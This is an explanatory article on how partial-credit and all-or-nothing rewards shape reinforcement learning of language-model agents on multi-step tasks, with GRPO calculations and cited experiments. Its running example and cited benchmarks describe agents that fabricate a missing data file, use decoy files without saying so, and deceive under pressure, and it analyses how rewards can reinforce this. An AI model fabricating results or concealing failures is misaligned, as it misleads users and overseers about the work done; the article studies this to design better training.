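# Partial credit and all-or-nothing rewards for multi-step tasks whose steps depend on each other

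## What a later step should earn when an earlier step has failed

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program attempts a task, a scoring rule turns the attempt into a number, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. AI developers use it to train agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks by calling tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. In many of these tasks, a later step is worth something only if an earlier step really succeeded. A developer who wants to reward partial progress must decide how much credit to give later steps after an earlier one has failed. Existing schemes give these steps anything from no credit to full credit, and the choice affects both how quickly a model learns and what it learns to do.

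Suppose three agents are each asked to download a company's sales file, clean the data, compute a forecast and write a report, but the file isn't at the address in the instructions. Agent A stops and tells the user the file is missing. Agent B invents a file, saves it under the expected name and completes the other three steps with the invented numbers. Agent C finds a genuine copy elsewhere, says where it came from and finishes the job.

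Agents like B are common. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran 11 language models on 200 tasks in which something in the environment was broken or missing. Some of these tasks closely resemble the sales example: the agent had to find a document online, save it under a given name and then do a second job, but had no tool for downloading. On average the models fabricated the file in 22% of such runs. When the document did not exist, the average was 45%, ranging from 0% for GPT-5 to 70% for one DeepSeek model. These figures are on the low side because the researchers counted an agent as honest if its answer or the file gave any hint that the content was synthetic. When they removed the second job and left only the download, all three models they retested admitted the failed download more often, but none fabricated files less often. The share of runs in which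 the DeepSeek model did not admit the failure fell from 90% to 70%, while GLM-4.5's fell only from 62.5% to 60%.

Newer models do better under ordinary instructions but much worse when the instructions induce them to deceive. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on tool-use tasks in which tools failed with explicit error messages. Under routine instructions, 2–24% of runs were deceptive. This rose to 27–81% when the instructions added a pressure, an incentive, an opportunity to cheat or a conflict between goals. An incentive had the largest effect on eight of the nine models. Neither benchmark shows whether a particular training reward caused the behaviour, because both test finished models. But both show that models make attempts like B's without being asked to, so a training run on tasks of this kind will probably contain some, and the reward will either encourage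 or discourage them.

### Policies, rollouts and advantages

*Part 1* of OpenAI's introductory course on reinforcement learning defines a policy as the rule an agent uses to choose its next action. For a language model, the policy is the model itself. In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe the model's action as the next token, a word or piece of a word, chosen based on the prompt and all the text so far. When the model is an agent using tools, that text also includes whatever the tools returned, such as the error message from a failed download.

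A rollout is one attempt at a task, from the instruction to the last action. During training, the model produces many rollouts of the same task, which differ because it picks its tokens partly at random. A, B and C can therefore be three rollouts of one policy. The reward is the number the scoring rule assigns to a rollout or to a step within it.

A score of 0.5 may be excellent on a hard task and poor on an easy one, so the training procedure needs a baseline to compare it with. The advantage is how far a rollout or a step scored above or below that baseline. As Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the update makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely.

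Training methods differ mainly in where they get the comparison level. PPO (proximal policy optimization), the older standard, trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect. That network is usually about as large as the model itself, which is expensive. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models for mathematics, introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, which drops the second network. The trainer samples a group of rollouts of the same task and uses the group's own average as the comparison level:

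advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

*DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 attempts per question, and DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used groups of 16. The same formula works for long agent tasks. *Dr. MAS* (2026) applies it to entire rollouts by teams of cooperating agents, with a single reward at the end of each rollout.

Suppose a group consists of A, B and C, and C receives a reward of 1 while A and B receive 0. The mean is 1/3 and the standard deviation is 0.47, so C's advantage is +1.41 and A and B each get −0.71. Training pushes the model towards C's behaviour and discourages A's and B's equally, even though one is an honest report and the other an invented file. If all three had received the same reward, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the group.

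Basic GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so the words in which B invents a file and those in which it correctly computes an average become more or less likely together. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of methods for dividing credit among steps, describes a case in which a single wrong tool call at the third turn brings the same penalty on dozens of correct actions after it. Agent rollouts commonly run from 10 to over 100 turns, and a single number for the whole attempt carries little information about any one of them, which is why there is interest in rewarding parts of a task.

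### Subgoals and dependency graphs

A subgoal is a part of a task whose completion a checker can judge separately from the whole. The sales task has four subgoals: download the data, clean it, forecast sales, and write the report. A prerequisite is a subgoal that the agent must actually achieve before a later subgoal counts as progress. For example, the agent can't forecast the company's sales without the company's sales figures, even if the arithmetic is correct. A task's dependency graph shows its subgoals, with an arrow from each prerequisite to the subgoals that need it. The graph for the sales task is a chain of the four subgoals in the order listed.

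Many tasks also have independent branches. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent shopping for a lotion of a certain size and scent below a certain price. Product type is a prerequisite for size and scent, because the right scent is useless on the wrong product. The price limit is independent of all three. If the agent picks body wash by mistake, its work on size and scent loses value until it switches to a lotion, but its work on price keeps its value.

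If the sales report must also have a page on competitors' prices, which the agent can collect from public websites, the task has a branch that doesn't depend on the sales file. An agent that fails to download the file, collects the prices anyway and then says what is missing has done one useful thing out of five. The order of events is a poor guide to which steps depend on each other. A grader that treated the task as a chain and cancelled credit for everything after the first failure would credit the prices only if the agent had collected them before the failed download.

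Chen and colleagues build the graph by writing general rules for each kind of task and having a language model fill in the subgoals of the particular case. Their automatic checks catch a badly formatted graph but cannot detect an arrow that is missing or points to the wrong place. Chen and colleagues also require separate evidence for each subgoal, because achieving a prerequisite does not show that the agent has achieved the subgoal that depends on it.

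### When a reward arrives, and what it depends on

Discussions of partial credit often confuse two separate choices. One is between outcome and process rewards. An outcome reward depends only on the final result, so it comes at the end, while a process reward depends on the intermediate steps and can be given at each one. *DeepSeek-R1* is the usual example of training on outcomes. For its reasoning tasks, the reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and the formatting was right, and the reasoning in between was not scored. Its developers avoided learned reward models for these tasks, both for outcomes and for steps, because they had found that a model learns to exploit them during large-scale training.

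The other choice is whether credit for one step depends on what happened at another. This choice is open whether the reward is given once at the end or after each step. A checker that opens the project folder once, after the agent has finished, can give a quarter of the reward for each acceptable file, or it can refuse credit for a forecast when the sales data beside it are bogus. A grader that scores every step as it happens faces the same choice at each one. *SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) mixes the two approaches. It breaks hard mathematics problems into ordered sub-questions, checks each answer and then gives the model a single reward at the end, in which a sub-answer counts only if all the earlier ones were correct.

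The distinction matters because step-by-step rewards alone may not fix the problem of B, although developers sometimes expect them to. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO with process rewards, in which a grader scores each step, the trainer normalises all the step scores in the group, and each token receives the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onward. In a group of just A and B, if A's attempt counts as a single failed step and the grader fails B's download but passes B's cleaning, forecast and report, the five scores are 0 for A and 0, 1, 1, 1 for B. Their mean is 0.6 and their standard deviation 0.49, so a fail becomes −1.22 and a pass +0.82. A's honest stop receives −1.22. The tokens with which B invents the file receive −1.22 plus three times 0.82, or about +1.22. Scoring each step changes when the reward arrives, but the three later steps still earn full credit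 after the failed one, so training reinforces the faked download even though the grader correctly failed it.

### What the three agents earn

Developers and examiners mostly use one of five rules. An all-or-nothing reward is 1 if the whole task succeeds and 0 otherwise. Independent partial credit scores each subgoal by its own check, whatever happened to the others. Gated credit gives a subgoal its share only if all its prerequisites have been met. Attenuated credit reduces the score for subgoals that rest on an unrepaired error, but doesn't cancel it. Follow-through credit, which is familiar from school exams, rewards a later step that is correct given its inputs, even if those inputs were wrong.

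The table shows what each agent earns when every step is worth 1/4 and the checker detects that B's download failed. The checker grades the later steps on form, so it looks for a tidy data table, a forecast by a valid method, and a complete report. The second row shows the all-or-nothing reward when the checker examines only the report.

| Reward rule | A stops and says so | B invents a file | C finds the file elsewhere |
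|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All-or-nothing, only the report checked | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Independent partial credit | 0 | 3/4 | 1 |
| Gated credit | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Attenuated credit | 0 | about 0.14 | 1 |
| Follow-through credit | 0 | 3/4 | 1 |

B's 0.14 comes from the weighting that Chen and colleagues use, in which credit shrinks with distance from the failed step. The cleaning, the forecast and the report get weights of e⁻¹, e⁻² and e⁻³, or 0.37, 0.14 and 0.05, and a quarter of their sum is 0.14. A slower decay would move B's score closer to 3/4, and a faster one would move it closer to 0. The weighting applies only if the grader marks the download as broken. If the grader marks it only as not yet established, B keeps the full 3/4.

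All-or-nothing and gated credit both give B nothing, but an agent that actually downloads and cleans the data and then gets the forecast wrong would earn 0 under all-or-nothing credit and 1/2 under gated credit. Independent and follow-through credit give B the same reward only because the checker grades the form of the work. If the checker compared B's work with the true cleaned data, the true forecast and a matching report, B's later steps would all fail their independent checks. Follow-through credit would still give B 3/4, since B handled the invented numbers correctly.

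The whole table also depends on the first check being accurate. If B's file passes as a successful download, B earns 1 under all five rules, however carefully the later steps are gated or attenuated. C's full marks similarly depend on the copy being genuine and the report naming its source. Guo and colleagues tested this case by leaving a readable decoy file in the same folder as the unreadable original, under a similar name. On average, the models used the decoy without saying so in 54% of runs.

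A earns 0 under all five rules because they reward only achieved subgoals, and accurately reporting that the first subgoal could not be met is not one of the four. Many users would rather have A's message than B's report, but every rule gives A the same reward as an agent that does nothing.

### How the payoffs turn into training

A model learns slowly from sparse rewards because almost every rollout on a hard task earns the same 0. Loose rewards give credit for some worthless work, so the model learns the wrong behavior. Both problems affect the advantages that GRPO computes, in ways that are not obvious from the rewards alone.

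With A, B and C in one group, independent partial credit gives A an advantage of −1.37, B +0.39 and C +0.98. Finding the real file (C) still earns the most, but inventing one (B) scores above average, so training makes invention more common. If the checker looks only at the report, B and C both get +0.71, and training doesn't favor a real file over an invented one. Attenuated credit gives A −0.86, B −0.55 and C +1.40, which discourages inventing a file, though slightly less than it discourages stopping honestly (A).

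That last result depends on C being in the group. Suppose the file doesn't exist, or no rollout finds it, and the group contains only A and B. All-or-nothing and gated credit give both rollouts zero reward and zero advantage, so the model learns nothing from the task. Independent credit gives A an advantage of −1 and B an advantage of +1. Attenuated credit gives the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards, and B's lead of 0.14 over A has the same effect as a lead of 0.75. Shrinking B's reward before feeding the total into plain GRPO therefore does nothing to discourage B in groups where no rollout succeeds. On agent tasks such as web shopping, Chen and colleagues keep the ordinary outcome reward for the whole rollout and use attenuated credit in a separate comparison between individual steps, so the two-rollout calculation does not carry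 over directly to their method.

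## Paying only for the finished task

The main weakness of an all-or-nothing reward is that success quickly becomes rare as tasks get longer. Suppose a task is a chain of n steps, and the model passes each step with probability p once the earlier ones are right. It then finishes the task with probability p^n. At p = 0.5, it finishes a four-step task once in 16 attempts and a ten-step task once in 1,024. With more reliable steps, success still becomes rare, but only on longer tasks. At p = 0.9, the model finishes a ten-step task 35% of the time but a fifty-step task only 0.5% of the time.

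Real chains can be harder than this formula suggests. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) linked grade-school word problems so that the answer to one became a number in the next. For example, a babysitter's pay in one problem set the price of a wallet in the next. The small open model Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct solved 83% of the single problems. If errors were independent, it would have solved 69% of two-problem chains and 39% of five-problem chains, but it solved 35% and 4%. Motwani and colleagues suggest that long chains need additional skills, such as keeping track of intermediate values.

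### Groups that teach the model nothing

GRPO learns from differences between rollouts of the same task. If the model finishes a task with probability P, all G rollouts in a group fail with probability (1 − P)^G. At p = 0.5, all eight rollouts in a group of eight fail about 60% of the time on the four-step task and 99% of the time on the ten-step task. With groups of 64, the size *DeepSeekMath* used, these figures fall to 2% and 94%.

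The gradient is the change that a training step makes to the model's parameters. To compute it, GRPO takes the change that would make each rollout more likely, multiplies it by that rollout's advantage and adds up the results. When every rollout fails, every advantage is 0. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the sum is then exactly zero, so the model learns nothing from the hardest problems.

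Early in training on long agent tasks, it is normal for every attempt in a group to fail. *Tev* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) presents a training set of long computing tasks that untrained open models solve about one time in ten or less. At a success rate of 5%, two thirds of groups of eight fail entirely, and at 1%, 92% do. The paper also shows eight attempts by the trained model to build a data warehouse from messy retail files. Two attempts submitted an incomplete warehouse, five ran out of room for more text, and one built a complete warehouse but never submitted it. Under an all-or-nothing reward, all eight earned 0.

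A single success in a group produces a gradient, but the gradient treats all failures alike. In a group of eight with one success, the successful rollout has an advantage of +2.65 and each failure has −0.38. A rollout that fails at the last step gets the same −0.38 as one that fails at the first, even on the steps it got right. In the sales task, if an agent downloads and cleans the real data but botches the report, the update discourages the download as strongly as it discourages inventing a file in another rollout. These errors average out over many groups because every success contains a real download, but this takes a lot of rollouts.

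Treating each token as a separate action doesn't help, because with a single reward at the end, the reward still to come is the same at every token (Jang, 2026, *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*). In the worst case, the noise in the gradient also grows with the square of the number of tokens.

### How fast the signal fades

Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, calculated how task length affects the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio, which is the size of its average divided by its standard deviation. They compared three rewards on tasks with n intermediate results, all of which the final answer requires. The sparse reward is all-or-nothing. The trajectory-level reward gives the whole rollout one score, the fraction of intermediate results it reached. The turn-level reward credits each turn only for the result reached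 in that turn. In the proof, an intermediate result counts only if the model has also reached all its prerequisites, so both kinds of partial credit are gated.

The table shows how the ratio changes with n, ignoring constant factors.

| Reward | General result | n independent parts | Strict chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | p^(n/2) | p^(n/2) | p^(n/2) |
| Trajectory-level | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/2) |
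| Turn-level | at least 1/log n | n^(1/2) | constant |

The sparse reward equals 1 with a small probability P, so its mean is P and its standard deviation is about √P. The ratio of mean to standard deviation is therefore about √P, or p^(n/2). Averaging over N rollouts multiplies this ratio by √N, so the trainer needs on the order of 1/P rollouts to keep it near 1. At p = 0.5, that is 16 rollouts for the four-step task and 1,024 for the ten-step task.

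The theorem assumes that the model attempts one result per turn, that each attempt succeeds with the same probability p once its prerequisites are in place, and that turns are otherwise independent. The chained word problems violate the assumption of a fixed p, since accuracy there fell faster than p^n. The general results for partial credit exclude dependency graphs in which a few hard steps are prerequisites for many later ones, because most rollouts then receive almost no credit and a rare one receives almost full credit. On such a graph, the turn-level ratio can fall to order n^(−1/2).

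Although the ratio for a strict chain is constant, at p = 0.5 the model completes only about one step on average, however long the chain is. The clear signal is therefore mostly about the early steps, and the model can learn later steps only after it becomes reliable at earlier ones. Even so, it has something to learn from at the start, which the sparse reward rarely provides on a long chain.

### Experiments on longer and longer tasks

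Fu and colleagues tested the prediction with a method they call progressive point matching. It takes a list of intermediate results from a reference solution and gives each segment of a rollout credit for the new ones it reaches. A rule for skipped prerequisites keeps the best strategy unchanged.

Their Multi-Countdown task consists of n independent puzzles, in each of which the model must combine four numbers to reach a target. The model receives the sparse reward only if it solves all of them. In Matrix Manipulation, the model applies a series of operations to a grid of numbers, such as rotating or mirroring it, and each operation starts from the result of the one before. On both tasks, the models learned faster with partial credit than with the sparse reward, and this advantage grew with n. It grew more slowly on Matrix Manipulation, where each step depends on the last, than on the independent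 puzzles, as the theorem predicts.

GSM-Infinite is closer to ordinary reasoning. It generates word problems of adjustable length in which some quantities depend on others. The responses have no natural turns, so Fu and colleagues cut each one into four chunks and had a Gemini model judge which intermediate results the response had reached. The table gives the success rate of Qwen3-1.7B after 400 million training tokens. For the process-reward row, the judge checked whether each chunk was logically correct, not whether it made progress towards the answer.

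| Training reward | n = 8 | n = 16 | n = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.134 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| Sparse | 0.684 | 0.084 | 0.091 |
| Process reward | 0.329 | 0.075 | 0.080 |
| Partial credit, trajectory-level | 0.758 | 0.334 | 0.089 |
| Partial credit, segment-level | 0.652 | 0.415 | 0.191 |

On the shortest problems, the sparse reward did slightly better than segment-level credit and twice as well as the process reward. At n = 16, the sparse reward hardly improved on the untrained model, while segment-level credit reached 0.415. By n = 24, only segment-level credit made much difference.

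In that last result, partial credit helped on long problems only when combined with a reward for finishing and a change to the training formula. Fu and colleagues added the all-or-nothing reward to the partial credit, and without that reward success at n = 24 fell from 0.191 to 0.063, close to the untrained model. They also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. With the division restored, success was 0.071, below the sparse reward's 0.091.

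Fu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 382 mathematics problems on which sixteen attempts of up to about 8,000 tokens had produced no correct answer. About 0.2% of rollouts contributed to training with the sparse reward, and about 95% with partial credit. Tested with a limit of about 16,000 tokens, the sparse-reward model solved 0.4% of problems at the first attempt, the same as before training. With partial credit, the figure was 3.5% after training with a limit of about 4,000 tokens and 3.9% with a limit of about 8,000.

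With the longer limit of 8,000 tokens, the model tended to guess an answer early and stop reasoning. Its chance of solving a problem at least once in eight attempts was 12.5%, compared with 14.8% for the model trained at 4,000. Fu and colleagues suspect that pressure to finish within the limit caused the guessing. The model trained at 4,000 tokens never finished successfully, so all its reward came from intermediate results and guessing brought no extra reward. They expect that training on the sparse reward alone could cause the same early guessing when the limit is tight but success is possible.

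The choice of reward mattered much less on more ordinary competition mathematics. Qwen3-4B's one-attempt score on AIME 2025, a set of problems from a US contest, was 56.0% with the sparse reward and 53.5% with partial credit. On HMMT 2025, another contest, it was 35.4% with the sparse reward and 37.9% with partial credit.

### The case for an all-or-nothing reward

These results support using the sparse reward when the model already succeeds some of the time. It rewards exactly what the developer wants, provided the final check covers the whole task. The developer also doesn't have to list subgoals, draw a dependency graph or decide how much credit each part should get. Jang writes that AI companies still mostly reward the whole attempt because whether an answer is helpful or a program passes its tests usually depends on the finished product, and scores for the parts are often wrong.

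Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, argue that the usual remedy for rare success should be more rollouts rather than partial credit. A group of rollouts is informative when it contains both successes and failures. If each of G rollouts succeeds with probability P, the chance of this is 1 − P^G − (1 − P)^G. For a task that the model solves 5% of the time, that is 34% with eight rollouts and 81% with 32. Partial credit also makes all-failed groups informative, but it can reward progress that never leads to a solution. An all-or-nothing reward avoids this because it rewards only solving the task.

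Pu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B this way on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to carry out everyday tasks in simulated apps, often over dozens of turns. The model's score on the standard test rose by more than 50 percentage points to 86.9%, the highest on the public leaderboard in February 2026. A similar recipe raised a smaller model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, by 16.6 points. These results show that long tasks don't always need partial credit, though the reward and the larger groups don't account for the whole gain, because the recipe also limited how far the model could move from its starting point and gave it more room to work at test time.

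Larger groups become impractical when success is very rare. Under the approximation Pu and colleagues use, a group needs about 32 rollouts to have an 80% chance of being informative when the success rate is 5%. For the ten-step task at p = 0.5, it needs about 1,650.

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that, as tasks get longer, learning from outcomes needs at most polynomially more data than learning from step-by-step feedback, so rewarding only outcomes is not inherently much harder. This is compatible with the exponential loss that Fu and colleagues found, because the proof assumes that the training data adequately cover the situations and actions that matter. A model that finishes a task once in 1,024 attempts rarely produces such data. Together, the results suggest that the main difficulty is getting the model to succeed at all. Developers have several ways to do this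 while keeping the all-or-nothing reward.

### Curricula

A curriculum starts with tasks the model can sometimes finish and makes them harder as the model improves. Motwani and colleagues trained their model on single word problems, then on chains of two, and so on up to five, rewarding only the final answer. Accuracy rose from 6.7% to 18.8% on four-problem chains and from 3.6% to 9.8% on five-problem chains. With the same amount of computation, accuracy on five-problem chains was 1.5% after training only on chains of that length and zero after training on a random mix of lengths.

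Their theoretical analysis, which assumes that the model doesn't forget earlier steps, explains the advantage. The number of rollouts needed for a useful update grows exponentially with the chain's length if the trainer starts with the full chain, but only in proportion to the length if the model masters each step before the trainer adds the next. Growth is similar with a reward for every step. To finish a ten-step task half the time, for example, the model must pass each step about 93% of the time, so the trainer adds a step whenever the model passes the newest one that often.

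The increases in difficulty also have to be small. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) analyses training on a mixture of task lengths and finds that large gaps between the lengths produce long periods of almost no reward, followed by sudden jumps in performance. Easy tasks can even make it harder to learn difficult ones. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) mixed 256 hard mathematics problems with 256 easier ones, and the model solved fewer of the hard problems than when it trained on those alone. They attribute this to interference, in which training keeps improving the model on problems where it already earns rewards, at the expense of problems where it doesn't.

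A curriculum makes the all-or-nothing reward less simple to use for agent tasks. To train an agent on the sales task in stages, the developer would need a version that ends after the download, another that ends after the cleaning, and a check for each. Creating these requires much of the same work as dividing the task into subgoals, which the all-or-nothing reward was supposed to avoid.

### Filtering by difficulty

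Another approach is to drop tasks that the model always or never solves. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) describes a typical filter, which keeps a task only if the model solves it 1 to 15 times in 16 attempts. *DRIFT* (2026) uses a narrower range for its standard updates. At success rates between 20% and 80%, at least 83% of groups contain both successes and failures.

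Filtering saves computation, but it can remove the tasks the developer most wants the model to learn. Qu and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct 32 attempts at each problem in a common mathematics training set, and it found a correct answer to fewer than half of them. A filter based on those attempts would discard the unsolved problems. Pu and colleagues keep the hardest tasks in training because they become the last source of useful groups once the model has mastered the easier ones.

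A handful of attempts also measures difficulty poorly. Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, repeatedly sorted 1,023 mathematics problems by whether a small model solved them more than 10% of the time. With 8 to 16 attempts per problem, two lists of hard problems overlapped by only 63–73%, and they estimate that 90% overlap would take about 242 attempts per problem. Of 218 hard problems that had earned no reward in at least one of five training runs, 116 received at least one correct answer in a later evaluation with 128 attempts per problem. Difficulty labels also go out of date as the model improves, so the filter in *Efficient Agentic Reasoning* retests the remaining tasks during training.

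### Starting from partial solutions

If the model can't complete a task from the beginning, the trainer can start it partway through. Qu and colleagues gave their model the opening of a written solution to continue. For each problem, they looked for the shortest opening from which the model succeeded at least once, and they trained on equal numbers of problems with and without this help. The model learned to solve more of the hard problems unaided, and its single-attempt success rate on competition mathematics rose from 48% before training to as much as 58%. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) describes a similar method that takes the openings from solution attempts saved from earlier work.

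A model that can finish a partial solution won't necessarily solve the full problem. When Qu and colleagues told the model not to repeat or revisit the steps it had been given, it solved more problems with those steps but fewer without them. They think that going back over the steps teaches the model how to reach them by itself. The method also has little effect when the model is too far from a solution. On the near-impossible problems that Fu and colleagues used, it raised first-attempt success to only 1.2%, compared with 3.5% for partial credit.

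Cai and colleagues use worked examples instead. In each of three rounds, they trained the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of its ability, then returned to ordinary GRPO with an all-or-nothing reward. Across five models, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts was 10.3 percentage points higher than after ordinary reinforcement learning. They still had to include easier problems when most of the set was out of reach, because with only unsolved problems, every attempt would again have failed in most groups.

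To start an agent from a partial solution, the trainer could place the real sales file in the folder before the rollout begins. The agent could then practise cleaning and forecasting with real data and earn the reward for finishing. But it would get no practice at finding the file or deciding what to do when it is missing, so the trainer would also need rollouts that start from the beginning.

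## Paying for each subgoal on its own

Curricula, filters and partial solutions change what the model practises on and leave the reward alone. Independent partial credit changes the reward, which becomes a weighted sum of the separate checks:

reward = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ

Here cᵢ is 1 if subgoal i passes its check and 0 if it fails, and the weights add up to 1. The all-or-nothing reward is the product of the same checks, c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ, so a single failure makes it 0. In the weighted sum, a failure lowers the reward only by that subgoal's weight.

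Summing the subgoal rewards lets GRPO compare rollouts even when none finishes the task. If the trainer gives a reward of 0.25 for each correct step of the four-step chain with p = 0.5, all eight rollouts in a group score the same about 0.4% of the time, compared with about 60% under the all-or-nothing reward. With ten steps, the partial-credit figure is still about 0.4%. These figures assume that every check compares the work with the true result, so no step passes after an earlier one fails.

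Differences in reward between rollouts help only if they train the model towards finishing the whole task. Theory and experiments both show that partial credit can instead leave the model stuck completing only some of the subgoals.

### How a mediocre answer attracts the policy

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that rewarding a mediocre answer can slow learning even if the answer deserves its reward. They analyse a simplified model with one prompt and a fixed list of possible outputs. Each output has a score, and a higher score makes the output more probable. Training changes an output's score at a rate of

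probability of the output × (its reward − average reward)

The first factor appears because the model learns more from outputs it produces often. The second factor is the advantage before GRPO divides it by the standard deviation. A common output that is slightly better than average can therefore gain probability faster than a rare one that is much better.

In an illustration by Shang and colleagues, the best output earns 1, a mediocre one earns 0.8 and three bad ones earn −1. In one version, the model starts out giving the best output a probability of 5%, the mediocre one 50% and the bad ones 45% in total, so the average reward is 0. The best output's score rises at a rate of 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, and the mediocre output's at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, eight times as fast. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the best output becomes rarer. As the mediocre output becomes more common, the average reward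 climbs towards 0.8, and the best output's advantage shrinks from 1 towards 0.2. The model then produces mostly the mediocre output for a while before it shifts to the best one. When Shang and colleagues cut the mediocre output's reward to −1, the model went straight to the best output.

Their Theorem 1 generalises this example. It assumes one best output, one mediocre output whose reward is above the initial average, and other outputs whose rewards are all below that average. It compares how long training takes to come close to the best possible reward when the mediocre output keeps its true reward and when that reward is cut to the minimum. Training with the true reward can take longer by any amount, provided the best output is rare enough at the start.

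If q is the best output's initial probability, the proof shows that training time is at most on the order of 1/q with the reward cut and at least on the order of 1/q^(14/13) without the cut. Making the best output a million times rarer only about triples the ratio between these bounds. The theorem therefore guarantees a delay but doesn't show that the delay is large relative to total training time, although the real delay may be much longer than the bounds imply.

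The theorem also assumes exact gradients, which account for every possible output, whereas real training uses a sample. This assumption seems harmless, since Shang and colleagues got much the same result when they repeated the illustration with sampled outputs. For multi-step tasks, the assumption that outputs have orthonormal features matters more. It means that training on one output doesn't directly change another's score. Shang and colleagues also analysed what happens without this assumption. If training on the mediocre output also raises the best output's score, the mediocre output doesn't necessarily slow progress towards the best one. If it lowers the best output's score, the delay grows and the policy may never reach the best output.

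### An easy constraint and a hard one

Shang and colleagues tested the idea on a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B. They added two constraints from IFBench, an instruction-following benchmark, to each of 4,000 ordinary prompts and trained the model on them with GRPO. One constraint, for example, requires the response to start with a verb. The partial-credit reward was 0.5 for each constraint the response satisfied, and the binary reward was 1 if it satisfied both and 0 otherwise.

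When the model initially satisfied the two constraints at similar rates, both partial credit and the binary reward tended to work. When it satisfied one much more often than the other, partial credit could teach it only the easier one. In these uneven cases, the binary reward taught both constraints in about half of the runs and neither in the rest, depending on whether the model happened to produce enough fully correct responses.

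Suppose a model satisfies an easy constraint 60% of the time and a hard one 2% of the time, independently, and that each probability p is a logistic function of its own score. A small rise in the score then increases p in proportion to p(1 − p). Under partial credit, where each constraint is worth half the reward, the gradient is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.12 for the easy constraint and 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.98 ≈ 0.01 for the hard one, about twelve times smaller. Under the binary reward, the expected reward is the product of the two probabilities, and the gradients are about 0.005 for the easy constraint and 0.012 for the hard one.

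The gradient for the hard constraint is about the same under both rewards, so in this simple setup partial credit does no harm unless learning the easy constraint makes the model worse at the hard one, for instance because responses that satisfy the first tend to violate the second.

This may explain an exception that Shang and colleagues report. For some pairs of constraints with very different initial rates, the model learned both quickly with partial credit. The binary reward sometimes failed on such pairs, especially when the model almost never satisfied both constraints at the start. Shang and colleagues chose which pairs to report in order to illustrate each kind of behaviour, so their experiments don't show how common each outcome is.

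### When one subgoal needs another

In these experiments, each constraint can be met without meeting the other. In a chain of subgoals, the effect of partial credit depends on what the checks measure.

If each check compares the work with the true result, a later subgoal can pass only if its prerequisites have passed, so success rates must fall along the chain. At p = 0.5, the agent completes the first of four steps half the time and the fourth only once in 16 attempts. These rates are as uneven as those that caused problems on IFBench, but here every complete solution contains the easy part. An agent that learns to download the real sales file has moved closer to finishing the report. In the theory's terms, training on the partial solution also makes the full one more likely. This fits Fu and colleagues' results on Matrix Manipulation, a strict chain.

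Partial credit can still stall learning on a chain if the easiest way to pass an early check leaves the agent unable to complete the later steps. Suppose the download check accepts any genuine sales data, and the agent finds a one-page annual summary more easily than the monthly figures. The summary earns a quarter of the reward but can't support a monthly forecast. If most rollouts use the summary, it has the same effect as the mediocre output, and the rollouts that look for the monthly figures become rarer. To avoid this, the check on a prerequisite has to test for whatever the later steps need.

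If the checks examine only the form of the work, later subgoals can pass without their prerequisites. The mediocre output may then be something like agent B's invented file, which scores 3/4. Practice at inventing files doesn't make the agent better at finding real ones. This resembles the worst case in the theory, in which training on the mediocre output makes the best output less likely.

When subgoals have equal weights, the more of them a task has, the less extra reward a rollout gets for completing the last one. A rollout that misses one subgoal out of two scores 0.5, but one that misses one out of ten scores 0.9. GRPO partly corrects for this by dividing by the group's standard deviation. If seven rollouts score 0.9 and one scores 1, the advantages are the same as if the seven had scored 0. Leaving out the division, as Fu and colleagues did, makes a separate reward for finishing more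 necessary.

### Fraction of tests passed, or all of them

Developers have compared the two kinds of reward most often on programming problems. Each problem comes with several unit tests, each of which runs the program on one input and checks its output. The trainer can reward the fraction of tests passed, known as the pass rate, or reward the program only if it passes them all. A program can pass any one test without passing the others, so the tests don't form a chain. But a fully correct program needs an algorithm that solves the whole problem, and a program without one can still pass some tests. *Beyond Binary* (2026) reports that in several collections of programming problems, partial success comes disproportionately from tests already easy for the model.

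Two teams that trained reasoning models in 2025 reached opposite conclusions about partial credit. In *Magistral*, a report on models from the French company Mistral, Rastogi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 24 billion parameters for 250 steps, rewarding it for the fraction of tests its code passed. Their trainer discards groups of solutions whose rewards are too uniform to learn from, and it discarded a third as much data with this reward as with the all-or-nothing one. But the model scored 2% lower on LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems, so they kept the all-or-nothing reward. They suspect that partial credit encourages incorrect solutions and is more sensitive to small differences between implementations.

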